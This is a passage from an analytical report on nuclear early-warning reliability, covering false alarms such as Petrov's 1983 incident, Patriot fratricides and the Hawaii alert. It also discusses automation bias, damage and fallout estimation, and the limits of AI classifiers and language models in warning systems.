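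The delay would allow officers to compare readings from more sensors, trace the missiles' origin and wait for confirmation that weapons had exploded. A NUDET report, which comes too late for launch on warning, would then become one of the most important checks. The president could also decide which forces to prepare based on the strength of the evidence. If the warning were doubtful, the president might prepare the submarines and land-based missiles but keep the bombers on the ground to avoid provoking the other side.

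Falcone and colleagues argue that the proposed policy would also help the operators who first report a warning. In a fictional scene set in 2028, an operator has less than two minutes to report a warning from a program whose raw data he can't see. Under the policy, he could report it and keep checking without fearing that a correction would come too late. They also think the policy would discourage an enemy from combining a real attack with false data to confuse the president into doing nothing.

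Doubts about a quick decision are much older than this proposal. In documents published by the National Security Archive (2019), a critic in the Carter administration wrote that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes, but that policy shouldn't require it. The Defense Department defended the option because it thought the possibility of a prompt launch strengthened deterrence. The Reagan administration then decided not to rely irrevocably on launch on warning, while leaving Soviet planners uncertain about what the United States would do. A public commitment to wait would remove some of that uncertainty, because an attacker would know that American missiles would probably still be in their silos when the warheads arrived.

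Falcone and colleagues answer that this matters less than it used to. They cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of American silo-based missiles survive a Russian first strike. Submarines at sea would add to that force.

But the surviving missiles are useless if nobody can give the order to fire them. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts soon after detection, leaving the United States dependent on whatever had taken off in time. This risk is the strongest reason not to wait, and it is also why the proposal has the president give the order in advance, while communications still work.

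That solution creates a new risk, because preventing a mistaken strike now requires a cancellation to get through. If a false alarm coincided with a communications failure like the one that cut SAC off in 1961, the crews would hold a valid order and hear nothing more. They might not know whether the president was dead or a line was broken. Falcone and colleagues recognise that an enemy could cause this deliberately by faking an attack convincingly on several systems and then cutting communications. They reply that the delay would leave time to find other ways to reach the crews, which should still exist because no real attack would have destroyed them.

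That reply is reasonable if the delay is hours long and the routes really are independent, but they don't specify how long the delay should be. Another option is to require a second message before the strike goes ahead. A communications failure after a false alarm would then prevent a launch instead of allowing one. But an enemy who destroyed the command posts in time could stop the second message, and so prevent the retaliation that the advance order was meant to guarantee.

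## Do human operators catch the machine's mistakes?

Every checking procedure in a command centre relies on someone noticing when the machine is wrong. Operators have sometimes done this with very little information. In other cases they accepted a false identification or caused the false alarm themselves.

### The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty near Moscow when Oko, the Soviet satellite warning system, reported the launch of an American missile. Within minutes it reported a second, and soon it had reported five. Petrov told TIME in 2015 that the satellites had reported the launches "with the highest degree of certainty". Earlier that month, on 1 September, Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner with 62 Americans on board, so an attack seemed more plausible than usual.

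Petrov knew the system unusually well. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was a software engineer who spent most of his time fine-tuning Oko's programs, and the Soviet Union had put the system into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. Russia Matters reports that he later said he doubted the alarm because he expected a real attack to be massive and because the ground radars showed nothing.

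The lack of radar detections was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it seems. A ground radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, which takes 10 to 15 minutes in the American timeline for a Russian attack. If Soviet radars needed about as long, they would have shown nothing in the first few minutes even if missiles were on their way. The small number of missiles reported was better evidence, although it depended on a guess about how the United States would start a war.

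Petrov said his task was to decide "how reliable the information sent by the computer was". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), he was not at all certain. He still told his commander that the system was giving false information, so he sounded more certain to his superiors than he was.

The likely cause was sunlight. In Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, Forden, Podvig and Postol calculate that a line from the satellite Cosmos 1382 through the missile field at Malmstrom in Montana would have pointed to the sun at the moment of the alarm. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, but with the sun, clouds and satellite lined up like this near the autumn equinox, high clouds could have acted as mirrors and sent far more infrared light than usual towards the satellite. There is also little air above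 high clouds to absorb that light. The three researchers call this a guess because they didn't know whether there were high clouds over Malmstrom that day, though later press accounts present it as an established finding. Programmers afterwards rewrote the software to filter out such reflections.

This record does not establish the popular claim that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war. His job was to watch the satellite data and report to his superiors. He could not launch anything, and the Soviet leadership would have made any decision to retaliate. The claim is also true only if the leadership would have fired on warning. Soviet forces were designed mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate with the missiles and submarines that survived. But Bruce Blair thought that leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated if officers had told them an attack was under way.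 Nobody can test whether they would have, and Petrov apparently never claimed to have saved the world.

### Patriot crews in 2003

In March 2003, at the start of the Iraq war, an American crew misjudged a similar report from their Patriot, an Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer had classified a British Tornado jet returning to base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew believed the missile was coming straight at them. They fired and killed both men in the aircraft.

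The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the many causes the British inquiry found. The computer's criteria had to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide, so they were broad enough to fit a Tornado descending to land. The Patriot's automatic identification query got no reply, probably because the aircraft's transponder had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. Some of the Patriot crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown a friendly aircraft.

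The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry concluded that if they had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to recognise false alarms.

Another Patriot crew shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war, nine of them successful and two against friendly aircraft.

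That 18% error rate is partly due to base rates. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, compared nine engagements of enemy missiles with about 41,000 flights by allied aircraft. The two mistaken shootings amounted to only one per 20,500 flights, but they made up almost one in five engagements because real targets were so rare. The Board also found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. A missing reply was therefore weak evidence that an aircraft was hostile.

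Hawley, a researcher at the Army Research Laboratory, traces the operators' trust to decisions made years earlier. Tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified targets, but the Army neither fully fixed the problem nor told operators about it in training. Over 25 years, the operators' job had changed from controlling the system to supervising its automatic functions, but their training was still mostly routine drills. According to an Army briefing in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to keep track of aircraft.

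The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained and had followed the rules. The Army's board called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. Both can be true, because the crew had completed its training but that training didn't prepare it for this kind of error.

### Hawaii, 13 January 2018

In Hawaii the mistake began with people. An officer at the state's emergency agency sent an alert to phones, televisions and radios telling people to take shelter, although no sensor had reported a missile.

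*False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) describes the events for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephones. Hawaii's emergency management agency was running an unannounced drill during a shift change. A supervisor telephoned the warning centre, pretended to be the US military's Pacific Command and played a recording. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included the sentence "This is not a drill".

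| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 8:05 | The supervisor starts the drill |
| 8:07 | A warning officer sends the live alert |
| 8:08 | The officer's own phone sounds, which shows the staff that the alert was real |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels further transmission, but this sends no correction to the public |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Facebook and Twitter |
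| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss a correction through the alert systems |
| 8:30 | They reach the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which agrees on the type of message in 45 seconds |
| 8:45 | A correction goes out to phones, televisions and radios |

The staff recognised the error almost immediately, but had no prepared way to withdraw the alert. The state's inquiry, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), found that the agency's 20-step checklist contained no procedure for a false alert. The agency had practised the checklist 26 times, and planners had already recognised that it needed an "all clear" message.

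Staff also mistakenly thought they had to consult FEMA before sending a correction. The call with FEMA was short, so this belief explains only part of the delay. The meeting about a formal correction began 20 minutes after the alert, and drafting and sending the message took another 14 minutes after the call. The agency has since written a template for corrections.

Accounts differ on why the officer sent the alert. State officials first said that someone doing a routine test had hit the live button, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *False missile alert raises questions about preparedness*. The officer later wrote that he had heard "This is not a drill" but not "exercise", and believed the attack was real. He refused to speak to the FCC, and Wiley said in January that the agency couldn't fully judge his credibility. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile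 alert cites human error* reports that the FCC accepted his explanation in its final report. Oliveira found that he had confused drills with real events at least twice before.

The software's confirmation prompt read only "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", with the same wording for tests and real alerts. A clearer prompt could stop someone who had picked the wrong item from a menu, but not someone who believed missiles were coming, because he would answer yes.

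A second officer could have prevented either mistake. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told the Senate that the officer who sent the alert was the only person who thought the attack was real, so a rule requiring a colleague's approval would have stopped the alert.

### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists call the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine *automation bias*. It causes errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. The Patriot shootings were errors of commission. An operator would commit an error of omission by dismissing other signs of a nuclear explosion because no sensor had reported one.

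*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It says that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

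Their own experiment is the most relevant recent one. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet did ten rounds. In most of them, an adviser suggested an answer after the cadet had chosen, and the cadet could then keep or change the choice. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI program or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. They also varied at random whether the advice was right.

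The team compared its results with a 2022 experiment in which Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. In that experiment, automation bias depended on people's knowledge of AI in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. For the comparison, the team used only the 702 of those participants who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university.

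| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all such rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong advice, after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Recorded as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all such rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, which is sensible because a tested system deserves more trust. This description made almost no difference to the public.

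The third row is much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues count 229 rejections by the cadets. If about half of the AI's advice was correct, the cadets received correct advice in roughly 258 of their 516 easier rounds, so they would have rejected it almost 90% of the time. The count probably includes rounds in which a cadet's first answer was already right, so there was nothing to change. If so, it doesn't measure algorithm aversion, and the similar figures for the two groups don't show that they were equally averse.

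The first two rows are sounder, but they don't prove that military training caused the difference, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. Cadets were right in 77% of practice rounds and the public in 52%, little better than chance, and people who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. The gap remains in the adjusted figures, which take practice scores into account, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of ability. The groups also differed in nationality and in when they took part, and only 45% of the cadets who received an invitation completed the survey.

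### From a laboratory task to a real alarm

People in the aircraft task had a better chance to check the machine's advice than many warning crews have. The analysis of wrong advice used only the easier rounds, because in the harder ones the experimenters had hidden one of the identifying features, so nobody could verify the answer. The cadets' 8.3% therefore applies when an operator can see the relevant evidence. An operator who sees only a computer's classification of a satellite signal is closer to the position of participants in the harder rounds.

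The advice in the experiment was also wrong about half the time, whereas a warning system is right about most of the launches it reports, which could make real operators more trusting. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Long experience with a good system may therefore leave a crew less prepared for its rare mistakes. Operators' skills may also fade, as they did among Patriot officers. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reports similar concerns about people who let AI do tasks they used to do themselves.

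High stakes could make officers more or less likely to catch the machine's mistakes. A cadet loses nothing by being wrong, but a warning officer may be frightened into checking everything again, or into following the machine to avoid responsibility for a missed attack. The experiment can't show which is more common. It also tested people alone, while officers in a command centre can consult other crews and sensor sites.

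Repeated false alarms may have the opposite effect to a long record of accuracy, because people stop responding to an alarm that has often been wrong (the "cry wolf" effect). Some loss of trust is justified, since past false alarms are evidence that the next alarm may also be false. Distrust becomes dangerous when operators extend it to an alarm backed by much stronger evidence, or stop checking alarms at all.

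These cases give little evidence about whether false alarms make people ignore later ones. After the Hawaii alert, one resident told The Christian Science Monitor that he would "think twice" before acting on another, but he was only one person saying what he intended to do after one false alert. In June 1980, American bomber crews started their engines for a second false alarm three days after the first, so one recent error didn't make them ignore the next. SAC's new rule of waiting for better evidence before alerting its crews also reflected a loss of trust, but SAC adopted it deliberately and still had a way to confirm a real attack, which a resident who ignores a phone alert does not have.

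### When a human check adds information

An operator's verdict is useful only if it differs between true and false alarms. Suppose the chance of an attack is 50% after a satellite alarm, as in the crisis example, and an operator accepts 95% of true alarms. The value of the check depends on how many false alarms the operator also accepts. The first two rows use rates close to those of the cadets and the public, only for illustration.

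| Share of false alarms the operator accepts | Chance of attack if the operator accepts the alarm | Chance of attack if the operator rejects it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8% | 92% | 5% |
| 18% | 84% | 6% |
| 95% | 50% | 50% |

The operator in the last row accepts true and false alarms equally often, so their approval is no evidence that an alarm is true. Approval by the best operator in the table multiplies the odds that an alarm is true by only about 12, compared with 990 for the independent radar in the earlier example.

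Operators can do better if they have information that the machine didn't use. Petrov compared the satellite report with radar data and with his own idea of what a real attack would look like. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little besides their own screen and an identification system that often failed. A second person can help even without new data, as in Hawaii, where the officer's colleagues heard the same recording and understood it was an exercise. But a colleague who sees the same misleading display may well make the same mistake.

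Extra time helps if new evidence can arrive before the crew must decide. The Tornado was about to change its flight path, so a short wait would probably have been enough. If the false display had stayed the same, more time would have helped the Patriot crew little unless they could call someone with other data.

Training can give operators experience with errors they rarely see in normal work. Instructors can insert realistic false alarms into exercises without warning and see whether crews reject them. According to Hawley, the Defense Science Board recommended similar training for Patriot, using confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". The recommendation is sensible, but it came from an accident investigation, not from a trial that compared crews with and without such training.

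A training exercise can lead to a false alert, as one did in Hawaii in 2018. Instructors have to keep exercises off the live system, which is why Oliveira recommended a separate practice computer. They also have to include scenarios in which the attack is real. If every alarm in training turns out to be false, crews may learn to reject alarms automatically, which is no more useful than accepting them all.

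Operators need permission to disagree with the machine. Patriot's organisational culture taught crews to trust the system without question. Petrov's superiors first praised him and then interrogated him repeatedly. He was later reprimanded for errors in his logbook, according to a press account on the National Security Archive's website. Officers who heard about this could have concluded that it was safer to pass an alarm on.

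Operators who are allowed to disagree with the machine should also be allowed to say they are unsure. If Petrov thought the chances were even, "possibly false, wait for the radars" would have been a more accurate report than "false". The confidence levels in American warning reports let an operator report some doubt instead of having to choose between an attack and a false alarm.

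## How far can an automatic damage estimate be trusted?

A report of a nuclear explosion can include its location, yield and height. Before anyone has seen the site, a computer can use these figures to estimate what the explosion destroyed and how many people it harmed. A slower method compares satellite images from before and after the explosion. The two methods go wrong for different reasons, because the first predicts what an explosion of that size should do and the second uses images of changes on the ground.

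### From yield to casualties

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Improvised Nuclear Device Case Study* lists the knowledge that such an estimate requires: weapon effects, damage to infrastructure, the spread of material through the atmosphere, and effects on health. A program first draws areas of blast, heat and initial radiation around the reported location. If the explosion was near the ground, the program uses the weather to predict the path of the fallout. It then lays these areas over maps of buildings and people and adds up the losses:

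expected casualties = sum of N × p over all map squares

where N is the number of people in a square and p is the chance that the predicted effects there kill or injure a person. This is why planners in the 1960s wanted the 477L system to report yield and height as well as location.

FEMA's *Planning Guidance for Response to a Nuclear Detonation* (2022) gives typical damage distances for a 10-kiloton explosion at ground level. Few buildings remain standing within about half a mile. Damage is substantial out to about one mile, and windows break with enough force to injure people out to about three miles.

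The distances for other yields follow from a simple rule. The energy of the blast spreads through a volume, and volume grows with the cube of the radius. The distance at which the blast falls to a given pressure therefore grows with the cube root of the yield:

R₂ / R₁ = (W₂ / W₁)^(1/3)

Doubling the yield increases the damage radius by about 26% and the area by about 59%. A tenfold increase in yield roughly doubles the radius, so FEMA's zone of moderate damage extends half a mile at 1 kiloton and one mile at 10 kilotons.

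Blast radius scales with the cube root of yield, so an error in yield causes proportionally smaller errors in the estimated radius and area. For the 1952 Nevada test, the timing of the second light peak led to an estimate of 13 kilotons instead of the true 19. Using that figure would make the estimated blast radius 12% too small and the area 22% too small. But a very uncertain yield still makes the area very uncertain. The range that Pilger and colleagues gave for Beirut, 0.13 to 2 kilotons, corresponds to a sixfold range in area.

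Burns reach further relative to blast as the yield increases, while initial radiation matters most for small bombs. A program therefore can't correct the areas for blast, burns and initial radiation by the same factor.

The casualty figure also depends on where people are. An office district has many more people at noon than at midnight. A good shelter cuts the dose from fallout by a factor of ten or more, so the number of radiation casualties depends partly on what people do after the computer makes its estimate.

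### When location or height matters more

Suppose a 10-kiloton bomb explodes one mile from the reported location. The real and predicted circles of moderate or worse damage both have a radius of one mile, but the predicted circle misses about 61% of the real one and includes an equally large area without that much damage. If the program instead had the right location but twice the true yield, its circle would be too large but would contain all of the real one.

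An error in location could distort the casualty estimate even more if the bomb exploded over a harbour and the program placed it over a crowded district.

An error in the estimated height of an explosion can add a whole type of hazard to a damage estimate or remove one. FEMA's planning scenarios include a 100-kiloton explosion at 1,000 feet, which would leave heavy fallout nearby, and another at 5,000 feet, which would leave little or no local fallout but spread blast and heat over a larger area. An error of 4,000 feet could therefore make a program leave out a dangerous fallout zone tens of miles long, or predict one that doesn't exist.

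The estimates of height and yield can also be wrong together. An analyst who mistakes the flash of a ground burst for that of an air burst may estimate twice the true yield, which makes the predicted blast area too large, and may also leave out the fallout.

### Why fallout is harder to predict

Fallout depends much more on the weather than the blast does. The blast is over within minutes, while fallout comes down over hours, through layers of air that may be moving in different directions. If a forecast has the wind direction wrong by 15 degrees, the centre of the predicted fallout will be about five miles off at a distance of 20 miles from the explosion.

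Officials chose days with simpler weather for American nuclear tests in Nevada, but the 43-kiloton Turk test still left fallout in three separate lobes because the wind blew in very different directions at different altitudes. Rain also complicates fallout patterns. Thirty-six hours after the Simon test of 1953, heavy rain brought down radioactive particles in the north-eastern United States.

The particles are also hard to predict. Large ones fall close to the explosion within hours, while small ones can stay in the air for days or weeks. Their size depends on what the fireball draws up, which in a city includes concrete and other building material. Buildings also block and redirect the airflow around the cloud. In 1955 a one-kiloton bomb buried 67 feet deep in Nevada produced an irregular cloud and left radiation that varied greatly over short distances, whereas a simple model would have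 predicted a smooth cigar shape.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Key Response Planning Factors for the Aftermath of Nuclear Terrorism* describes a better model, which includes terrain and winds in three dimensions. This should avoid the crudest errors, but the estimate still depends on facts that nobody has yet measured, such as how much debris the explosion lifted. Fallout models may also average radiation over a square mile or more, so they can miss a dangerous spot a few streets wide.

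### The satellite maps of Beirut

Satellite images can show damage even if the yield is unknown. Ordinary photographs are easiest to interpret, but cloud, smoke and darkness can block the view. Radar satellites work in all three conditions because they send out their own radio waves and record the echoes. A collapsed building reflects these waves differently from an intact one, so an analyst can look for places where the echo has changed. Construction work or moved vehicles can also change it.

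Three days after the explosion in Beirut on 4 August 2020, NASA JPL's *NASA Maps Beirut Blast Damage* (2020) presented a radar-based map made with the Earth Observatory of Singapore. The caption called it a map of "likely damage", which is accurate because the satellite measured changes in radar echoes and analysts inferred damage from them.

Engineers then checked the map by inspecting 172 buildings in person within a month and later using street-level photographs to classify damage to façades. According to Spatial Source's *Mapping buildings after the Beirut blast* (2021), the satellite maps distinguished severely damaged buildings from undamaged ones well, but were less effective for moderate damage.

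In the conference abstract *Blast Impacts of August 2020 Beirut Explosion From Ground Observations*, Sadek, Dabaghi and colleagues reported that the maps matched façade damage better than structural damage. Their later journal paper reported the opposite. The maps are therefore good evidence of where the worst damage was, but weaker evidence of what happened to a particular building.

This limitation would matter after a nuclear explosion. FEMA tells rescuers to start in the moderate damage zone, where they can save the most lives. Few people survive closer in, and most injuries further out aren't life-threatening. The moderate damage zone includes some collapsed buildings, which radar should detect, but also many standing buildings with badly injured people inside.

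### Classifiers in unfamiliar disasters

Many newer programs use neural networks to judge the damage to each building. These networks often learn from xBD, a dataset released for the 2019 xView2 competition. It contains satellite images from before and after several types of disaster, with an outline and a damage label for each building (*Keep Your Friends Close, and the Right Neighbours Closer*, 2026).

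xView2 tested programs on new images from disasters they had already trained on. Rescuers need to know how a program performs in a new disaster, and the BRIGHT Challenge of 2026 tested this directly. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level*, describe the results. Each program received a photograph from before the disaster and a radar image from after it, and had to outline every building and label it intact, damaged or destroyed. The training data covered 14 events, including explosions and armed conflict. The final test used two others, a wildfire in California and a hurricane in Jamaica.

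| Program | Score on familiar disasters | Score on the two new disasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organisers' basic program | 0.184 | 0.021 |
| Leader on familiar disasters | 0.513 | 0.069 |
| Highest score by any team | 0.513 | 0.182 |

The maximum score is 1. The score depends on how accurately the program drew the outlines of buildings as well as how it labelled them, so 0.182 doesn't mean that it labelled 18% of buildings correctly. The task was also harder than comparing two photographs, because the program had to match a photograph to a radar image. But the task and the scoring were the same in both columns, so neither explains the drop between them.

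A team's rank on familiar disasters also only weakly predicted its rank on new ones. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order. Even the winning score may be higher than rescuers could expect on the first day, because the teams had the new images, without labels, for a week before the deadline, and the winners used them to adapt their program.

*Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping* (2026) identifies two differences that can cause errors in a new disaster. Damage looks different, and a different share of buildings is damaged. The second difference is the base-rate problem again. Suppose a program learned from a disaster that destroyed 5% of buildings, and it detects a pattern that is ten times as common in destroyed buildings as in others. It will estimate about a 34% chance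 that the building is destroyed and probably label it intact. In a district where 80% of buildings are destroyed, the chance given the same pattern is about 98%.

Other tests show that accuracy depends on the disaster. *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025) reports good results for wildfires, floods and tsunamis, which change large continuous areas, but its method detected no damage from an earthquake in Mexico. The method used coarser satellite images, so this result may not apply to sharper ones. Scores were generally lower when the training data included nothing from near the test area.

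Damage-assessment programs are improving. *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains* (2026) reports that changes to a leading program raised its performance by 0.8% to 5% on familiar data and by up to 27% on disasters it had not been trained on. But Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026) write in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* that performance on unseen events and regions remains an open problem.

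No satellite has ever recorded a nuclear explosion in a city, so none of these programs has been trained on images of one. Their errors also tend to cluster geographically, according to *Keep Your Friends Close, and the Right Neighbours Closer*. A program could therefore get a whole neighbourhood wrong while its total for the city looked reasonable.

### What responders should do with the first model

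In the United States, the Interagency Modeling and Atmospheric Assessment Center (IMAAC) supplies the federal forecasts. According to FEMA's planning guidance, a first forecast should reach emergency operations centres within 15 to 30 minutes. FEMA's *Nuclear Detonation Response Guidance* (2023) allows up to 60 minutes from the time IMAAC receives the necessary information.

People near the explosion shouldn't wait for a damage estimate. FEMA wants officials to tell everyone within 50 miles to get inside at once, unless the officials already know where the fallout is going. This instruction works even if the estimates of yield, height and wind are all wrong.

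FEMA treats the model as a first sketch of the danger zones, which responders then correct with what they see and measure.

| Part of the estimate | What should correct it |
| --- | --- |
| Blast zones | Reports and photographs of broken windows, collapsed buildings and blocked roads |
| Whether there will be heavy fallout | The colour of the cloud's cap (dark suggests fallout, white suggests little), then radiation readings |
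| Extent of the fallout | Radiation readings on the ground and from aircraft, each with its time |
| Fires | Continuous reports, because fires spread and merge |
| Casualties | Numbers and types of injuries at each location |

The most urgent radiation reading is 10 roentgens per hour (R/h), the edge of the zone where radiation could soon injure people outdoors. Where readings are higher, responders should stay sheltered except for brief lifesaving work. Readings below 0.01 R/h also show where people can evacuate safely.

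FEMA asks responders to repeat fallout readings at least every 30 minutes. The usual rule for the decay of fallout shows why:

dose rate at t hours = dose rate at 1 hour × t^(−1.2)

Once the fallout has settled, the radiation drops by almost 40% between one hour and an hour and a half after the explosion. By seven hours, it is about 90% lower than it was at one hour. A reading without a time can therefore make a place seem far more dangerous than it is. While fallout is still arriving, an old reading can make a place seem safer than it is.

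### Expected damage and observed damage

FEMA compares responders' reports to the pixels of a picture. A blank pixel means nobody has reported from that place yet, and FEMA tells operations centres to seek information there first. But centres draw their zones from models as well as reports, so a display can easily show a prediction for a place where nobody has reported.

Suppose a model predicts 800 destroyed buildings in a district, 400 in each half. Analysts have images of only one half, where they find 150 destroyed buildings. If the display adds that count to the prediction for the other half, it will show 550. Someone who sees only that total can't tell that analysts have checked only half the district, or that the model predicted more than twice as many destroyed buildings there as they found. Rescuers could go to the wrong streets or avoid a road that is open.

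Maps can create the same confusion even when they show no totals. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has software that places predicted plumes over satellite images and street maps. This helps people see which streets may be affected, but a sharp outline on a real photograph can look like something the satellite recorded. A display can prevent this by using different symbols for predictions, image classifier results and reports from people on the scene, showing the time of each, and leaving unchecked areas visibly blank.

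Officers in a military command centre may mistake a damage estimate for confirmation of an attack. If a sensor falsely reports an explosion over a base, a program will calculate the same damage and casualties as it would after a true report. The estimate therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds of an attack unchanged. But an officer who sees the base marked as destroyed may count the alarm and the damage as two pieces of evidence. On 3 June 1980, when the Pentagon's screens showed 220 missiles, a map filled with calculated damage could have made it harder to notice that nobody had reported any explosions.

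## What changes when AI sorts the signals or writes the assessment?

A warning system could use artificial intelligence in two ways. A *learned classifier* labels sensor data, for example as a missile, a satellite fragment or a nuclear flash. It relies on patterns learned from past examples, whereas engineers wrote the rules for older sensors such as the bhangmeter. A *language model*, the kind of program behind chatbots, could merge reports from sensors and intelligence agencies into a written assessment. A classifier can give an event the wrong label or score, and a language model can also add a statement that was in none of the reports it received.

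### What is in use and what is only planned

American warning systems are already partly automatic. Software detects and tracks possible launches, and human operators interpret the results (Agahi 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation). In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce the number of false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi says the benefits depend on the software working, and gives no sign that it has entered service.

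In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, announced plans for a more ambitious tool. It would combine information from satellites, radars and other intelligence sources and find connections that analysts might miss. It could include a classifier, a language model or both.

Other public statements are less specific. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* says AI is beginning to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise and lists intelligence analysis and decision support among its uses, but names no warning system that relies on AI. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with the former White House arms control official Pranay Vaddi, describes AI as "starting to creep into" command and early warning. According to Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026),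 a US budget law set aside $115 million to speed up "nuclear national security missions" with AI. That wording could cover weapons design or maintenance as easily as warning.

| Country | Classifier for warning data | Language model for warning assessments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | In development in 2024, with no public confirmation of use | No confirmed use, though a planned tool would combine sensor data and intelligence |
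| China | Published research on combining sensor data, with no confirmed use | No confirmed use |
| Russia | No confirmed use | No confirmed use |

The gaps in this table are weak evidence that the systems don't exist, because all three countries keep the details of their warning systems secret, and software is harder to observe from outside than a missile or a radar.

A chatbot can affect nuclear warning even if nobody installs one in a command centre. The Pentagon offers its staff general-purpose AI tools through its GenAI.mil platform, and TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* reports that more than 1.3 million people used the platform within five months. Some of the intelligence that reaches warning officers may already contain text or conclusions from a language model.

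### What a classifier could improve

Warning crews have had far more launches to sort during recent wars than on a quiet shift. A program that rejects obvious false tracks would leave them more time for the doubtful ones.

AI could make alarms much more reliable. The satellite in the earlier example detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Suppose a classifier removes 90% of those false alarms and wrongly rejects one real attack in 1,000. An alarm that passes the classifier then has a likelihood ratio of about 9,900 instead of 990. The chance that it is real rises from 0.1% to about 1% on an ordinary day, and from 50% to 91% in the crisis. The share of missed attacks grows only from 1% to 1.1%.

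A classifier could also save time in some steps, but not all. In Blair's timeline of a Russian attack, a satellite detects the missiles after one minute and crews report their confidence after four. Faster software might save part of those three minutes. It can't speed up the radar confirmation, which has to wait until the missiles rise above the horizon.

Agahi suggests using AI to watch the sensors themselves for unusual readings that point to a fault. This could help because equipment faults caused several of the best-known false alarms, but ordinary software can catch many of them. After June 1980, for example, NORAD added programs that compared each outgoing warning with the original data. AI would be more useful for slow or complicated faults that nobody had thought to write a rule for, such as a gradual change in the background light that a satellite records.

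A program that learns what normal readings look like will flag anything abnormal, and a large missile attack would be more abnormal than anything a sensor had recorded. If the program could suppress data it classified as faulty, it might hide a real attack. It is safer for the program to warn the crew about a suspected fault and leave the data on the screen.

### Why its reliability is hard to show

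Engineers can test a missile classifier on thousands of real launches, because countries regularly fire missiles in tests and wars. Those launches show whether it can recognise a missile, but not whether it would recognise a nuclear attack on the United States or Russia, because they include no such attack.

For nuclear explosions, the shortage of examples is even worse. No country has tested a bomb in the atmosphere since 1980, and older sensors recorded the explosions before that. If a classifier recognises n explosions without a miss, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below roughly

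3 / n

The Vela satellites recorded 41 confirmed explosions before the disputed flash of 1979. A classifier that recognised all 41 could still miss up to about 7% of explosions. Engineers would need about 3,000 explosions to show that it missed no more than one in 1,000, and all countries together have set off fewer than that. False alarms are easier to test because lightning and other harmless causes triggered the Vela sensors hundreds of thousands of times. If a classifier rejected 300,000 such triggers without an error, its false alarm rate for similar triggers would probably be below one in 100,000.

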